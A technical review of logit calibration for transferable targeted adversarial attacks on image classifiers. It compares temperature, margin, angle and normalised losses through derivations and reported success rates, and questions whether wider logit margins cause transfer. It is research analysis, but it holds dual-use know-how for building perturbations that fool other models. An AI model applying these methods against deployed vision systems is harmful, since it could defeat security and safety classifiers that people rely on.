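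Temperature has a third use, during training. *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax for Classification* (2025) reports that training with a high temperature made classifiers much more robust to gradient-based untargeted attacks. Training this way changes the classifier's weights, whereas an attacker who calibrates logits does not change the weights of the surrogate or the target.

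### Dividing by a constant

The simplest form of logit calibration replaces each logit $z_i$ with $z_i/T$ and then applies cross-entropy as usual. The gradient with respect to the surrogate's features becomes

$$\frac{\partial L_{CE}^{T}}{\partial \phi} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_i \hat{p}_i\,(W_t - W_i) = -\frac{1-\hat{p}_t}{T}\,(W_t - \bar{W}_T)$$

where $\hat{p}_i$ is the probability of class $i$ after the division. The vector $\bar{W}_T$ is again an average of the competitors' weight vectors, now weighted by these new probabilities.

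Weng and colleagues argue that dividing the logits by a temperature $T$ should help because it delays saturation. If cross-entropy saturates when the margin reaches $v$, the true margin can grow to $vT$ before the loss saturates, because the loss now depends on the divided margin. For example, a temperature of 5 would delay saturation from a margin of 10 to a margin of 50. In their plots for ResNet-50, the target's logit and its average margin over the top 20 competitors kept rising with $T=5$ and with $T=20$.

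That argument is about the size of the gradient, which a sign update ignores. But temperature also changes the gradient's direction. For example, suppose the surrogate gives the target class a logit of 20 and three competitors logits of 12, 10 and 0. The last three columns of the table show the competitors' weights in $\bar{W}_T$, which are their shares of the attack's push.

| $T$ | Target's probability | $1-\hat{p}_t$ | Push against 12 | Push against 10 | Push against 0 |
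|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9996 | 0.0004 | 0.88 | 0.12 | almost 0 |
| 5 | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| 50 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.29 |

At $T=1$, the attack pushes mostly against the target's nearest competitor, whose logit is 12. At $T=50$, it pushes almost evenly against all competitors, which is close to simply raising the target's logit, for a reason derived in the next part.

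If the attack adds raw gradients to the momentum, the factor $1-\hat{p}_t$ matters as well as the gradient's direction. At $T=1$, a gradient computed at this point in the attack would then have about 0.04% of the weight of one of the first gradients, compared with about a quarter at $T=5$. The factor $1/T$ does not affect this comparison because it is the same in every iteration.

With 1,000 classes, a given temperature evens out the push much more than it does with four. If the example had 997 competitors with a logit of 0 instead of a single such competitor, they would together receive about 0.5% of the push at $T=1$ and 98% at $T=5$. The effect of a temperature depends on how many classes there are and how widely their logits spread. That spread differs between surrogates and changes during the attack. The best $T$ varies from one surrogate to another, as this would suggest.

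### Why a large temperature gives the logit loss

As $T$ grows, all the divided logits approach zero, and softmax gives each of the $N$ classes a probability close to $1/N$. Substituting this into the gradient gives

$$\frac{\partial L_{CE}^{T}}{\partial \phi} \approx -\frac{1}{NT}\sum_i (W_t - W_i) = -\frac{1}{T}\left(W_t - \frac{1}{N}\sum_i W_i\right)$$

The vector in brackets gives the direction of relative cross-entropy, which agrees with the limit that Zhang and colleagues derived. To reach the logit loss, Weng and colleagues assume that the weight vectors of all the classes sum to about zero. This leaves $-W_t/T$, the gradient of the logit loss divided by $T$. A sign update discards the constant factor, so the two attacks take nearly the same steps.

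Weng and colleagues state this assumption without measuring it. The best evidence for it comes from Zhang and colleagues, who found that the 1,000 logits ResNet-50 produces for an image added up to 0.01 on average, while their absolute values added up to about 1,830.

The logits can sum to nearly zero even if the weight vectors don't cancel out, because the sum of the weight vectors could be a long vector at right angles to the features. This would hardly affect the attack if the logits still sum to about zero as the image changes, because the summed vector would then contribute almost nothing to the gradient with respect to the pixels.

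Training with cross-entropy also gives a reason to expect the class weight vectors to cancel. Their gradients add up to zero at every step, so plain gradient descent leaves the sum of the vectors at its starting value, and weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, shrinks it. Zhang and colleagues give only a tentative explanation, but one of their experiments fits this account. When they changed the loss so that its derivatives with respect to the logits no longer summed to zero, the sum of the logits drifted away from zero and training did not converge.

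The results show the predicted similarity. Attacks transferred from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 succeeded 72.3% of the time with cross-entropy at $T=100$ and 71.8% of the time with the logit loss.

### Dividing by the gap between the two highest logits

A fixed temperature leaves the attacker with a value to tune for every surrogate. The second form that Weng and colleagues propose avoids this by computing the divisor from the logits at each iteration:

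$$\hat{z}_i = \frac{z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(2)}}$$

where $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(2)}$ are the highest and second-highest logits. In the example the gap is 8, so the logits become 2.5, 1.5, 1.25 and 0. The target's probability is then 0.58, and the push divides into 0.50, 0.39 and 0.11.

Once the target class has the highest logit, its divided margin over the highest competitor is always exactly 1. With a single competitor, its probability would be

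$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-1}} \approx 0.731$$

and each further competitor lowers it. However wide the true margin becomes, $1-\hat{p}_t$ therefore stays above 0.269. The target's probability can also never round to 1, which rules out the arithmetic problem that can affect plain cross-entropy at wide margins. The gradient still shrinks, because the formula divides it by the gap, but only in inverse proportion to the gap. Under plain cross-entropy, it shrinks exponentially.

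The attack must treat the gap as a constant when it computes the gradient. Suppose the target's logit in the example rises from 20 to 24. With the divisor held at 8, the loss falls from 0.55 to 0.37, as intended. If the divisor instead grows with the gap to 12, the loss rises to 0.60, so an attack that also differentiated the gap would lower the target's logit. Weng and colleagues found that the margin form widened the margin, which implies that they held the divisor constant.

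Because the gap usually widens as the attack proceeds, this form behaves like a temperature that rises over time. When the target is about to overtake the true class, the gap is close to zero and the loss pushes almost entirely against the true class. Later, it pushes more evenly against all the non-target classes and behaves more like the logit loss.

The journal version of the paper compares this form with the targeted DLR loss, an earlier loss that also divides by a gap:

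$$L_{DLR} = \frac{z_y - z_t}{z_{(1)} - (z_{(3)} + z_{(4)})/2}$$

The DLR loss requires the true class $y$ and does not use cross-entropy. Weng and colleagues call it very similar to the logit loss, but doubling every logit doubles the target's logit and leaves the DLR ratio unchanged. Like Po+Trip, the DLR loss therefore does not reward a wider margin in itself.

### The angle to the target class's weights

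The third form works on the vectors that produce the logits. If we ignore the constant $b_i$, a logit is the length of the class's weight vector times the length of the feature vector times the cosine of the angle between them. Weight vectors differ in length from class to class, so Weng and colleagues divide each logit by both lengths, which leaves only the cosine.

Cross-entropy would work badly on such small numbers. Even if the target had a cosine of 1 and the other 999 classes all had $-1$, softmax would give the target a probability of just 0.7%. Weng and colleagues therefore drop softmax and maximise the target's cosine directly:

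$$L_{cos} = -\frac{W_t \cdot \phi(x')}{\|W_t\|\,\|\phi(x')\|}$$

(In their 2026 review, Wang and colleagues describe this form as minimising the cosine similarity, but the minus sign means that the attack maximises it.)

Differentiating with respect to the features gives

$$\frac{\partial L_{cos}}{\partial \phi} = -\frac{1}{\|\phi\|}\left(\frac{W_t}{\|W_t\|} - \cos\theta\,\frac{\phi}{\|\phi\|}\right)$$

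where $\theta$ is the angle between the two vectors. The first term in the brackets points the same way as the logit loss. The second removes the part of that push that would only make the feature vector longer. No competitor appears in the formula.

Finding the angle in the example requires the lengths of the feature and weight vectors as well as the logits. If the target's weight vector has length 1 and the feature vector has length 40, a logit of 20 corresponds to a cosine of 0.5. Doubling the feature vector would double the logits to 40, 24, 20 and 0 and the margin over the highest competitor from 8 to 16, but leave the cosine at 0.5.

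### Results with a single surrogate

Weng and colleagues (2023) tested the losses on 1,000 images with a perturbation budget of 16, adding MI, DI and TI to every attack. The table shows targeted success rates after 300 iterations, averaged over five runs. The last column gives results for cross-entropy at $T=5$ combined with the angle loss.

| Surrogate → victim | Cross-entropy | Logit loss | $T=5$ | Margin | Angle | $T=5$ plus angle |
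|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 → DenseNet-121 | 42.7% | 71.8% | 77.8% | 76.5% | 77.2% | 82.4% |
| ResNet-50 → VGG-16 | 29.1% | 62.4% | 66.1% | 65.7% | 65.2% | 72.2% |
| DenseNet-121 → ResNet-50 | 18.4% | 43.5% | 47.5% | 47.2% | 47.8% | 61.9% |
| VGG-16 → ResNet-50 | 0.6% | 11.6% | 6.9% | 12.0% | 0.5% | 2.3% |
| Inception-v3 → ResNet-50 | 1.8% | 2.0% | 2.1% | 1.7% | 2.6% | 2.4% |

On the first pair, the logit loss beat cross-entropy by 29 points, and the three calibrations beat the logit loss by 5 or 6. The calibrations were within about a point of one another on each of the first three pairs, so these results give little reason to prefer any one of them. The angle loss made faster progress early on, reaching 38.9% after 20 iterations on the first pair, compared with 33.3% for $T=5$ and 31.4% for the logit loss.

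Combining $T=5$ with the angle loss improved results further, especially from DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50, where the combination beat either loss alone by 14 points. There was no such gain from combining $T=5$ with the margin form, which gave 77.2% on the first pair. Weng and colleagues attribute this to the two losses having very similar gradient directions, which makes sense because both apply cross-entropy to logits divided by a single number. The angle loss does not depend on the competing classes or the length of the features, so it is more likely to add something different.

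The results were quite different with VGG-16 as the surrogate. The angle loss did no better than plain cross-entropy. A temperature of 5 did worse than the logit loss, and adding the angle loss to $T=5$ made the results worse still. The margin form did best, but it beat the logit loss by less than half a point. VGG-16 seems to need a higher temperature than ResNet-50, and the margin form may suit VGG-16 because the form's divisor can grow during the attack. Weng and colleagues do not explain why the angle loss failed.

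The angle loss also complicates the earlier explanation of Po+Trip. Neither loss rewards larger logits as such, yet attacks from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 succeeded 77.2% of the time with the angle loss and 54.8% with Po+Trip. Ignoring the overall size of the logits may explain why the margin levels off under Po+Trip, but it is not enough on its own to make a loss transfer poorly.

The journal version of the 2023 paper has the same figures for these pairs and adds several experiments. In one, Weng and colleagues used a ResNet and a VGG of a different depth as surrogates, and they conclude that networks with fewer layers usually need a higher temperature, based on two networks from each family.

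Calibration made little difference in another experiment, which replaced the convolutional networks with architectures between which few attacks transferred. Between two vision transformers, cross-entropy reached the target class 1.1% of the time after 20 iterations, and $T=5$ raised this to 1.7%. Between two networks built from simple fully connected layers, the rates were 2.7% with cross-entropy, 3.5% with $T=5$ and 3.8% with the margin form. All these attacks succeeded every time on the surrogate.

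The journal version also applies calibration to untargeted attacks, where it helped less. Attacks transferred from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 succeeded 85.2% of the time with plain cross-entropy, 86.8% with $T=5$ and 87.4% with the margin form. On CIFAR-10, the success rate from a small ResNet to a DenseNet rose from 61.9% to 64.0% with $T=5$ and to 64.5% with the angle loss.

Untargeted attacks benefit less from calibration, probably because their cross-entropy gradient does not tend to vanish and so needs less correction. An untargeted attack lowers the probability $p_y$ of the true class, and its gradient contains the factor $1-p_y$, which rises towards 1 as the attack succeeds.

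### The normalised form

The best choice among the 2023 calibrations depended on the surrogate, which is inconvenient for an attacker using a new one. Weng, Luo and Li (2024), in *Improving Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attack via Normalized Logit Calibration*, looked for a form that would suit all surrogates. On 1,000 images and several networks, they measured the margin of the highest logit over the mean $\mu$ of all the logits, and their standard deviation $\sigma$. The margin varied widely between images, but by a similar amount on every network. The standard deviation also differed between networks.

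They noticed that ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 had similar logit distributions and that attacks transferred well between them. From this they suggest that networks with similar logit distributions share more decision boundaries, so reducing the variation between images and between models should help transfer. One pair of networks is weak evidence for this, particularly since the two also have similar architectures.

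The obvious way to remove the variation is to standardise the logits and add a temperature:

$$\hat{z}_i = \frac{z_i - \mu}{\sigma T}$$

Subtracting $\mu$ has no effect because softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so this form just divides the logits by $\sigma T$. The example's logits have a standard deviation of 7.1, so they become 2.8, 1.7, 1.4 and 0 before division by $T$. As the attack raises the target's logit, $\sigma$ rises too. According to Weng and colleagues in 2024, this growing divisor makes the probabilities too even.

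Their preferred form also takes the target's margin over the mean into account. It divides every logit by

$$C = \frac{z_{(1)} - \mu}{\sigma T}$$

and then applies cross-entropy. Once the target has the highest logit, its divided margin over the mean of all classes is exactly $\sigma T$. The temperature works in reverse here, since a larger $T$ makes $C$ smaller and the probabilities less even. The 2024 experiments used $T=2$.

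The example has a mean of 10.5, so $C$ is $9.5/(7.1 \times 2)$, or about 0.67. Dividing by this would make the logits larger, but only because the example has so few classes. The highest of $N$ numbers can be at most $\sqrt{N-1}$ standard deviations above their mean, which is 1.7 for four classes and 31.6 for 1,000, so with $T=2$, $C$ cannot exceed 15.8 on an ImageNet classifier. For a typical photograph on ResNet-50, Zhang and colleagues measured a highest logit of 16.9 and a standard deviation of 2.45, which would make $C$ about 3.4.

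The normalised form therefore behaves like a temperature that varies with the image but stays moderate. Neither $\sigma T$ nor the gap between the two highest logits has such an upper limit. A limit could well be useful on ResNet-50, where moderate temperatures worked better than very high ones.

### How the forms compare

The 2024 paper compares all these forms except the angle loss. Its attacks replaced DI with a variant that enlarges the image and then shrinks it back to its original size. The table gives targeted success rates averaged over eleven convolutional networks and five transformers. "Robust ResNet-50" is a ResNet-50 adversarially trained with very small perturbations.

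| Surrogate | Logit loss | $T=5$ | $T=10$ | Margin | Division by $\sigma T$ | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 34.8% | 37.3% | 37.1% | 37.1% | 36.3% | 37.8% |
| Robust ResNet-50 | 55.7% | 58.8% | 57.6% | 58.5% | 57.0% | 60.6% |
| DenseNet-121 | 24.2% | 25.5% | 25.7% | 25.4% | 25.3% | 26.1% |
| Inception-v3 | 9.2% | 9.3% | 9.3% | 9.5% | 9.4% | 9.4% |

The normalised form has the highest average with three of the four surrogates, but it leads the best fixed temperature by only 0.5 points on ResNet-50 and 0.4 on DenseNet-121. Another table in the same paper gives slightly lower averages for the normalised form with the same baseline attack: 37.7% on ResNet-50, 59.6% on the robust ResNet-50 and 25.3% on DenseNet-121. These figures would reduce its lead over the best fixed temperature to 0.4 points on ResNet-50 and 0.8 on the robust ResNet-50, and would put it behind both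 fixed temperatures and the margin form on DenseNet-121.

The averages are higher than for the victims alone because the sixteen networks include the surrogate. The paper's results for individual networks show that excluding it lowers the logit loss's average from 34.8% to 30.6% with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, and from 9.2% to 3.2% with Inception-v3. Including the surrogate has little effect on the ranking of the losses, since the attacks almost always succeed on it whichever loss they use.

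The attacker still has to choose a constant, $T$, when using the normalised form. One experiment added the method's other component, which mixes in features from unaltered images. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate and ten convolutional networks as victims (again including the surrogate), average success was 76.9% at $T=1$, 80.6% at $T=2$ and 81.8% at $T=5$. With DenseNet-121 as the surrogate, $T=2$ did better than $T=5$ (74.8% against 73.3%).

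The comparison also omits VGG-16, the surrogate on which the 2023 calibrations differed most. VGG-16 seems to need high temperatures, so the ceiling on $C$ might even be a disadvantage there. The claim that the normalised form suits a wide range of surrogates has therefore still not been tested on the hardest case.

### Related work from 2025 and 2026

*Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025) presents the closest recent method to the margin form. It rescales the logits in cross-entropy by an amount that depends on the gaps between the highest ones. Unlike the margin form, this rescaling is meant to reduce numerical error in the gradient. The paper analyses targeted attacks separately before and after they succeed on the model that supplies the gradients. An accurate gradient on that model is useful, but it does not by itself make an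 example more likely to transfer.

Other researchers have addressed saturation by returning to the logit loss. *Generating Transferrable Adversarial Examples via Local Mixing and Logits Optimization* (2025), which covers attacks on classifiers of aerial and satellite images, attributes the tiny gradients of cross-entropy to softmax. It replaces cross-entropy with the plain logit loss and adds a term that penalises fine-grained noise in the perturbation. In their 2026 review of attack losses, Wang and colleagues still describe logit calibration in terms of the three forms from 2023.

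## Does a wider logit margin cause better transfer?

Weng and colleagues designed calibration to widen the logit margin on the surrogate, because they expected a wider margin to carry an image across the decision boundaries of other models. The reasoning has four steps:

1. For any given image, the surrogate's margin and the victim's margin differ by no more than a limited amount.
2. If the surrogate's margin is larger than that amount, the victim's margin must be positive, so the victim predicts the target class.
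3. Calibration widens the surrogate's margin.
4. Calibration therefore makes more examples transfer.

Calibration improved transfer from ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 in the experiments, but a wider logit margin is a poor explanation of the improvement. The surrogate's and target's margins can become very different during an attack, and rescaling the surrogate's logits can make its margin as wide as we like without affecting transfer.

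### How far apart two models' margins can be

Let $G_s$ and $G_v$ be the target class's logit margin over the highest-scoring other class on the surrogate and on the victim. Suppose that $|G_s - G_v| \le \Delta$ for every image the attack can produce. Then $G_v \ge G_s - \Delta$, so every image with $G_s > \Delta$ transfers. This guarantee is useful only if the bound holds for a $\Delta$ small enough that an attack can push $G_s$ above it.

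The transfer results suggest that the difference between the surrogate's and the victim's margins usually grows as the surrogate's margin widens. If an image reaches the target class on the surrogate but not on the victim, the target's margin is positive on the surrogate ($G_s$) but not on the victim ($G_v$), so the two differ by at least $G_s$. With the logit loss on ResNet-50, the target's average margin over the top 20 competitors grew throughout 300 iterations, yet 89.1% of the finished images failed on Inception-v3. Unless the failed images all had unusually narrow margins on ResNet-50, the difference between the two models grew too.

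We should expect this from an attack that optimises only the surrogate's output, because a pixel change that raises the margin on the surrogate alone lowers the loss just as much as one that works on every model. Two networks can therefore give the same labels to ordinary photographs but different labels to an image optimised against one of them.

General measures of similarity between networks also do not limit how much two networks' logit margins can differ. *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (Klause and Bunzel, 2025) compared convolutional networks from torchvision, a library of image models. It used centered kernel alignment, which scores how similarly two networks' activations arrange the same inputs. Scores ranged only from 0.32 to 0.57, with a mean of 0.45, while the success of some transferred attacks varied greatly. A decision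 tree could predict transfer success with over 90% accuracy for some attacks, but the results varied between subsets of the data. Centered kernel alignment also ignores the overall size of the activations, so two networks could score high and still have very different logit margins.

### A theorem about margins and disagreement

The strongest evidence for the first two steps comes from a different kind of attack. In *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack*, Jiang, McDonagh and colleagues (2026) use an image generator to produce a picture of a main subject, such as a teapot, with a secondary object, called the carrier, in the background. They use gradients from ResNet-50 to steer the generator towards the target class, and the changes can be much larger than a normal perturbation budget allows.

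Their theorem assumes an ideal classifier whose probabilities $p^*$ reflect what an image really shows. The target's margin over the highest competitor, in probabilities rather than logits, is

$$\gamma^* = p^*_t - \max_{y \ne t} p^*_y$$

For each victim $m$, the theorem measures disagreement with the ideal classifier by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two give identical probabilities:

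$$D_m = \sum_y p^*_y \log\frac{p^*_y}{p_{m,y}}$$

If the average of $D_m$ over the victims is at most $\bar\kappa$ and $\gamma^*$ is positive, the share of victims that predict the target class is at least

$$1 - \frac{2\bar\kappa}{(\gamma^*)^2}$$

or zero if this is negative.

In the proof, Pinsker's inequality implies that no class's probability differs between the two classifiers by more than $\sqrt{D_m/2}$. In the worst case, the target loses that much and its closest competitor gains as much, so the victim's margin is at least $\gamma^* - \sqrt{2D_m}$. The victim therefore predicts the target whenever $D_m < (\gamma^*)^2/2$. Markov's inequality limits the share of victims with a larger divergence to $2\bar\kappa/(\gamma^*)^2$.

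For example, if the average divergence is 0.1, an ideal margin of 1 guarantees transfer to at least 80% of victims, and a margin of 0.5 guarantees at least 20%. Below a margin of about 0.45, the theorem gives no guarantee. The actual transfer rate can be well above the guaranteed minimum, so a higher minimum does not prove that more examples transfer.

To compare carriers, Jiang and colleagues also assume that the ideal margin does not shrink as the carrier becomes more like the target class, and that the same limit $\bar\kappa$ holds for every carrier. The second assumption rules out one type of carrier making the classifiers disagree more than another.

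An argument for calibration must use the surrogate in place of the ideal classifier. The proof still works, since it only requires $p^*$ to be a set of probabilities, but the result gives almost no support for calibration. At a logit margin of 10 over a single competitor, the surrogate's probability margin is already 0.9999. Widening the logit margin to 50 adds almost nothing to the guarantee, although calibration is supposed to help in this range.

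The assumption about disagreement also becomes circular when the surrogate gives the target a probability close to 1. The divergence is then approximately $-\log p_{v,t}$, the victim's cross-entropy for the target class, so the condition $D < 1/2$ means that the victim gives the target a probability above about 0.61. Assuming that the two models stay close on such an image therefore means assuming that the image transfers.

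The carrier experiments show that success on the surrogate can be a poor predictor of transfer. In one version of the attack, Jiang and colleagues painted the carrier into the background and then applied the adversarial changes. On the surrogate, ResNet-50, 95.0% of 600 images were classified as the target when the carrier was a different kind of object, and 99.7% were when it was an instance of the target class. On five other classifiers, the target was among the top five predictions for 3.0% of images with a different kind of object as the carrier and 52.1% of those with a target-class carrier.

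These are success rates rather than margins, and much of the difference arose because other models recognised a target that was already in the picture. Before any attack, pictures with a target-class carrier had the target among the top five predictions about 36% of the time, averaged over the classifiers and three versions of the method. This suggests that transfer depends on evidence that other models can also use, which the surrogate's success rate doesn't measure.

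### Multiplying every logit by ten

Multiplying the weights $W_i$ and constants $b_i$ of a trained surrogate's last layer by 10 makes every logit, and therefore every margin, ten times larger. The order of the classes stays the same for every image, so the network's decisions don't change.

Multiplying the surrogate's logits by ten makes an existing adversarial image's margin on the surrogate ten times as wide, but doesn't change the image or its effect on any victim model. The raw logit margin therefore cannot cause transfer. The margin relative to a quantity that scales with the logits, such as their standard deviation, still could.

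This also means that no single temperature can be best for all networks. Dividing the enlarged logits by 50 gives the same numbers as dividing the original ones by 5, so if $T=5$ works best on the original network, $T=50$ must work best on the enlarged one, even though the two networks classify every image identically.

In Weng and colleagues' experiments, using $T=0.5$, which is equivalent to doubling ResNet-50's last layer, reduced the success rate of cross-entropy on DenseNet-121 from 42.7% to 19.5%. Using $T=5$, which is equivalent to dividing the last layer by 5, raised it from 42.7% to 77.8%. Much of the weakness of plain cross-entropy on this pair is therefore due to the scale that the surrogate's logits happened to have after training.

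We can check each loss by substituting $10z_i$ for $z_i$:

| Loss | Effect of multiplying every logit by 10 | Same attack? |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy with a fixed $T$ | The divided logits become ten times larger | No, unless $T$ is also ten times larger |
| Logit loss | The gradient becomes ten times larger in every iteration | Yes |
| Margin form | The logits and the gap between the top two both grow tenfold | Yes |
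| Angle loss | The target's weight vector and its length both grow tenfold | Yes |
| Division by $\sigma T$ | The logits and $\sigma$ both grow tenfold | Yes |
| Normalised form | The logits grow tenfold but the divisor stays the same | No, unless $T$ is ten times smaller |

The normalised form fails because when the logits grow tenfold, the numerator and denominator of its divisor, $C = (z_{(1)}-\mu)/(\sigma T)$, do too, so the factor of 10 cancels in $C$ but remains in the logits. Weng and colleagues introduced this form in 2024 to suit networks whose logits have different standard deviations, but according to the published formula, it does not correct for a difference in scale.

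One 2024 experiment by Weng and colleagues is consistent with this. They tested the attack with and without an added step that computes gradients on several copies of the image with the pixel values scaled down. Without this step, replacing the logit loss with the normalised form raised average success by 2.9 points on ResNet-50 and by 3.9 points on an adversarially trained ResNet-50. With it, the same replacement lowered success by 0.3 and 1.7 points. They suggest that scaling down the pixel values changes the size of the features, which would also change the size of the logits. They did not run this test with the margin form or with division by $\sigma T$, so it is not clear whether a loss that does not depend on the scale of the logits would have avoided the drop.

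With a loss that does not depend on logit scale, the attacker does not need to retune the loss when two networks differ only in the size of their logits. This property does not guarantee that the loss is effective, since Po+Trip also has it and transferred much less often than the logit loss.

### What temperature can change

Now suppose that a classifier has only two classes, the target $t$ and a competitor $c$. The gradient of cross-entropy with temperature is

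$$\frac{\partial L_{CE}^{T}}{\partial \phi} = -\frac{1-\hat p_t}{T}\,(W_t - W_c)$$

The temperature changes only the positive factor in front of the vector. A plain sign update does not depend on this factor, so, apart from rounding, the attack takes the same steps at $T=1$ and $T=100$ and produces the same image.

Weng and colleagues explain saturation with a two-class example, but calibration could not improve an attack with only two classes and a plain sign update.

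With 1,000 classes, temperature also determines the relative weight the attack gives to lowering each of the 999 competing logits. Apart from rounding, this is the only way temperature can affect a plain sign update. If calibration helps a plain attack, it must do so by distributing these weights more usefully, and any wider margin would be a result of that.

If the code adds raw gradients to the momentum, a higher temperature also gives later gradients more weight, even with two classes. The 2023 experiments all used momentum, so we can't tell from them how much of the improvement comes from each effect.

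If transfer depends on how the push is divided among the competing classes, calibration should help less when there are fewer of them. The 2022 comparison of losses on CIFAR-10 cannot test this, because plain cross-entropy already succeeded so often that it left little room for improvement.

### Success peaks at moderate temperatures

The direct evidence that calibration widens the margin comes from the 2023 plots of 50 adversarial examples on one surrogate, ResNet-50. The curves for $T=50$ and $T=100$ closely resembled the curve for the logit loss. The plots do not cover the angle loss or VGG-16, the surrogate on which the calibrations differed most.

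According to Weng and colleagues, saturation begins at a margin proportional to the temperature $T$. If transfer improves because saturation begins later, raising $T$ should help, or at least do no harm. The table shows the results after 300 iterations.

| $T$ | ResNet-50 → DenseNet-121 | ResNet-50 → VGG-16 | DenseNet-121 → ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 19.5% | 11.0% | 6.2% |
| 1 | 42.7% | 29.1% | 18.4% |
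| 2 | 67.7% | 53.9% | 36.1% |
| 5 | 77.8% | 66.1% | 47.5% |
| 10 | 77.0% | 66.4% | 49.3% |
| 20 | 74.3% | 63.6% | 46.2% |
| 50 | 72.7% | 62.9% | 44.8% |
| 100 | 72.3% | 61.9% | 44.7% |
| Logit loss | 71.8% | 62.4% | 43.5% |

Attack success peaks at a temperature of 5 or 10 on all three pairs, then falls by about five points. With 1,000 images, a one-point difference between neighbouring temperatures could be chance, but the same pattern appears on each pair. Saturation cannot explain the fall, because saturation that begins at a margin of 10 without calibration would begin at 200 with $T=20$ and at 1,000 with $T=100$, which is far beyond the range of the plots.

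How the attack divides its push among the competing classes may explain the whole curve. At $T=0.5$, it pushes almost entirely against the competitor with the highest logit, which may be high only because of a quirk of the surrogate. At $T=100$, it pushes about equally against all 999 competitors, including hundreds that no model is likely to confuse with the image. A moderate temperature spreads most of the push across the more likely competitors.

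The results for shorter attacks also fit this explanation. After 20 iterations from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, $T=2$ was slightly ahead of $T=5$ (34.2% to 33.3%), but after 300 iterations $T=5$ was ahead by ten points. The target's lead is still small early in an attack, so a low temperature may be enough to spread the push. As the logits move further apart, the same spread requires a higher temperature.

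The sweep does not rule out every version of the margin explanation. The target's margin over its most likely competitors might be widest at $T=5$, since the attack pushes harder against those classes than it does at $T=100$. Testing this would require the final margins at each temperature alongside the success rates.

With VGG-16 as the surrogate and DenseNet-121 as the victim, the success rate rose from 0.3% at $T=1$ to 7.8% at $T=5$ and 13.8% at $T=20$, close to the logit loss's 13.9%. Larger logits on VGG-16 would explain why it needs a higher temperature, which is consistent with the multiplication argument. But the angle loss, which does not depend on logit scale, reached only 0.5% on this pair, so VGG-16 must differ from the other surrogates in more than logit scale.

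### Targets that the classifier ranks low

An attack on a low-ranked target starts with a much larger negative margin to overcome. If calibration works by widening the margin, the calibrated losses should do particularly well on these targets. Weng and colleagues chose targets by their rank in the classifier's predictions for the original image and transferred attacks from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121.

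| Loss | Rank 2 | Rank 200 | Rank 500 | Rank 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 77.4% | 26.9% | 23.7% | 7.0% |
| Logit loss | 83.7% | 74.5% | 71.5% | 52.4% |
| $T=5$ | 91.3% | 77.1% | 75.8% | 58.8% |
| $T=10$ | 89.0% | 81.0% | 79.2% | 62.5% |
| Margin form | 87.4% | 61.3% | 51.6% | 23.0% |
| Angle loss | 92.4% | 80.3% | 79.2% | 66.3% |

At rank 1,000, a temperature of 10 beat the logit loss by about 10 points, compared with 5 points on the targets supplied with the data set. The angle loss did better still, even though it does not reward widening the margin only by lengthening the feature vector. This suggests that turning the features towards the target class matters more than increasing the size of the logits.

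The margin form did surprisingly badly, and its divisor may be part of the reason. Until the target ranks first, the divisor is the gap between two other classes and doesn't reflect the target's progress. When that gap is close to zero, the gradient becomes very large and points almost entirely away from the top-ranked class. A low-ranked target probably takes longer to get past this stage.

The 23.0% figure is also open to doubt. The logit loss did about as well on the data set's own targets (71.8%) as on targets at rank 500 (71.5%), which suggests that the data set's targets are spread across the ranks. Yet the margin form scored 76.5% on the data set's targets and only 51.6% at rank 500. Cross-entropy has a similar mismatch, with 42.7% and 23.7%. In 2020, Zhao and colleagues also found that cross-entropy scored 25.1% at rank 1,000, compared with 7.0% here. Some difference between the experiments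 may have affected these two losses in particular. The margin form needs another test on low-ranked targets before we can conclude that it fails on them.

### How the surrogate's own training matters

Training can also change the size of a classifier's logits. With ordinary labels, the training loss keeps falling as the correct class's margin grows. With label smoothing, the loss is lowest at a finite margin, because a small share of the correct class's target probability is divided equally among all the classes. With 1,000 classes and a 10% share, that margin is $\ln 9001 \approx 9.1$ over every other class.

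Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, found that label smoothing makes a classifier a much worse surrogate even though it shrinks the logits, which suggests that smaller logits alone are not enough to improve an attack. They also tested three ways of altering the training images. Mixup blends two images and their labels, CutMix pastes part of one image into another and mixes the labels accordingly, and Cutout blanks out part of an image without changing its label.

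The surrogates were a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The table shows targeted success on DenseNet-121 with a perturbation budget of 16, averaged over three training runs. Each pair of figures lists the result for a mild version of the training method first, then for a strong one.

| Surrogate's training | CIFAR-10 | ImageNette |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.4% | 60.3% |
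| Label smoothing | 23.9%, 27.0% | 6.3%, 3.7% |
| Mixup | 50.9%, 16.9% | 25.1%, 3.7% |
| CutMix | 29.6%, 4.7% | 9.4%, 2.5% |
| Cutout | 82.1%, 48.5% | 62.3%, 52.5% |

Label smoothing reduced attack success by more than two thirds on CIFAR-10 and by about nine tenths on ImageNette. Cutout, the only method that doesn't change the labels, reduced it the least. The researchers also report that transfer was worst with the methods that made the surrogate most accurate on new images, so an attacker should not choose a surrogate by its accuracy alone.

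Zhang, Hu and colleagues explain transfer by two properties other than the margin. Gradient similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two models' gradients, and smoothness is greater when the surrogate's gradient changes less as the image changes. They derive a lower bound on untargeted transfer, argue that this bound improves with both properties, and expect the targeted case to be similar. All four training methods reduced gradient similarity, generally by more at stronger settings. Label smoothing made the surrogate smoother on both data sets, but transfer fell.

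Like the raw margin, the smoothness measure depends on the scale of the logits. It is the largest curvature of the cross-entropy loss, so multiplying the last layer by 10 changes it without changing any decision. Label smoothing could therefore make a network appear smoother partly by changing the scale of its logits. The cosine between gradients ignores their length, so it is less affected, although with more than two classes the scale of the logits can also change a gradient's direction.

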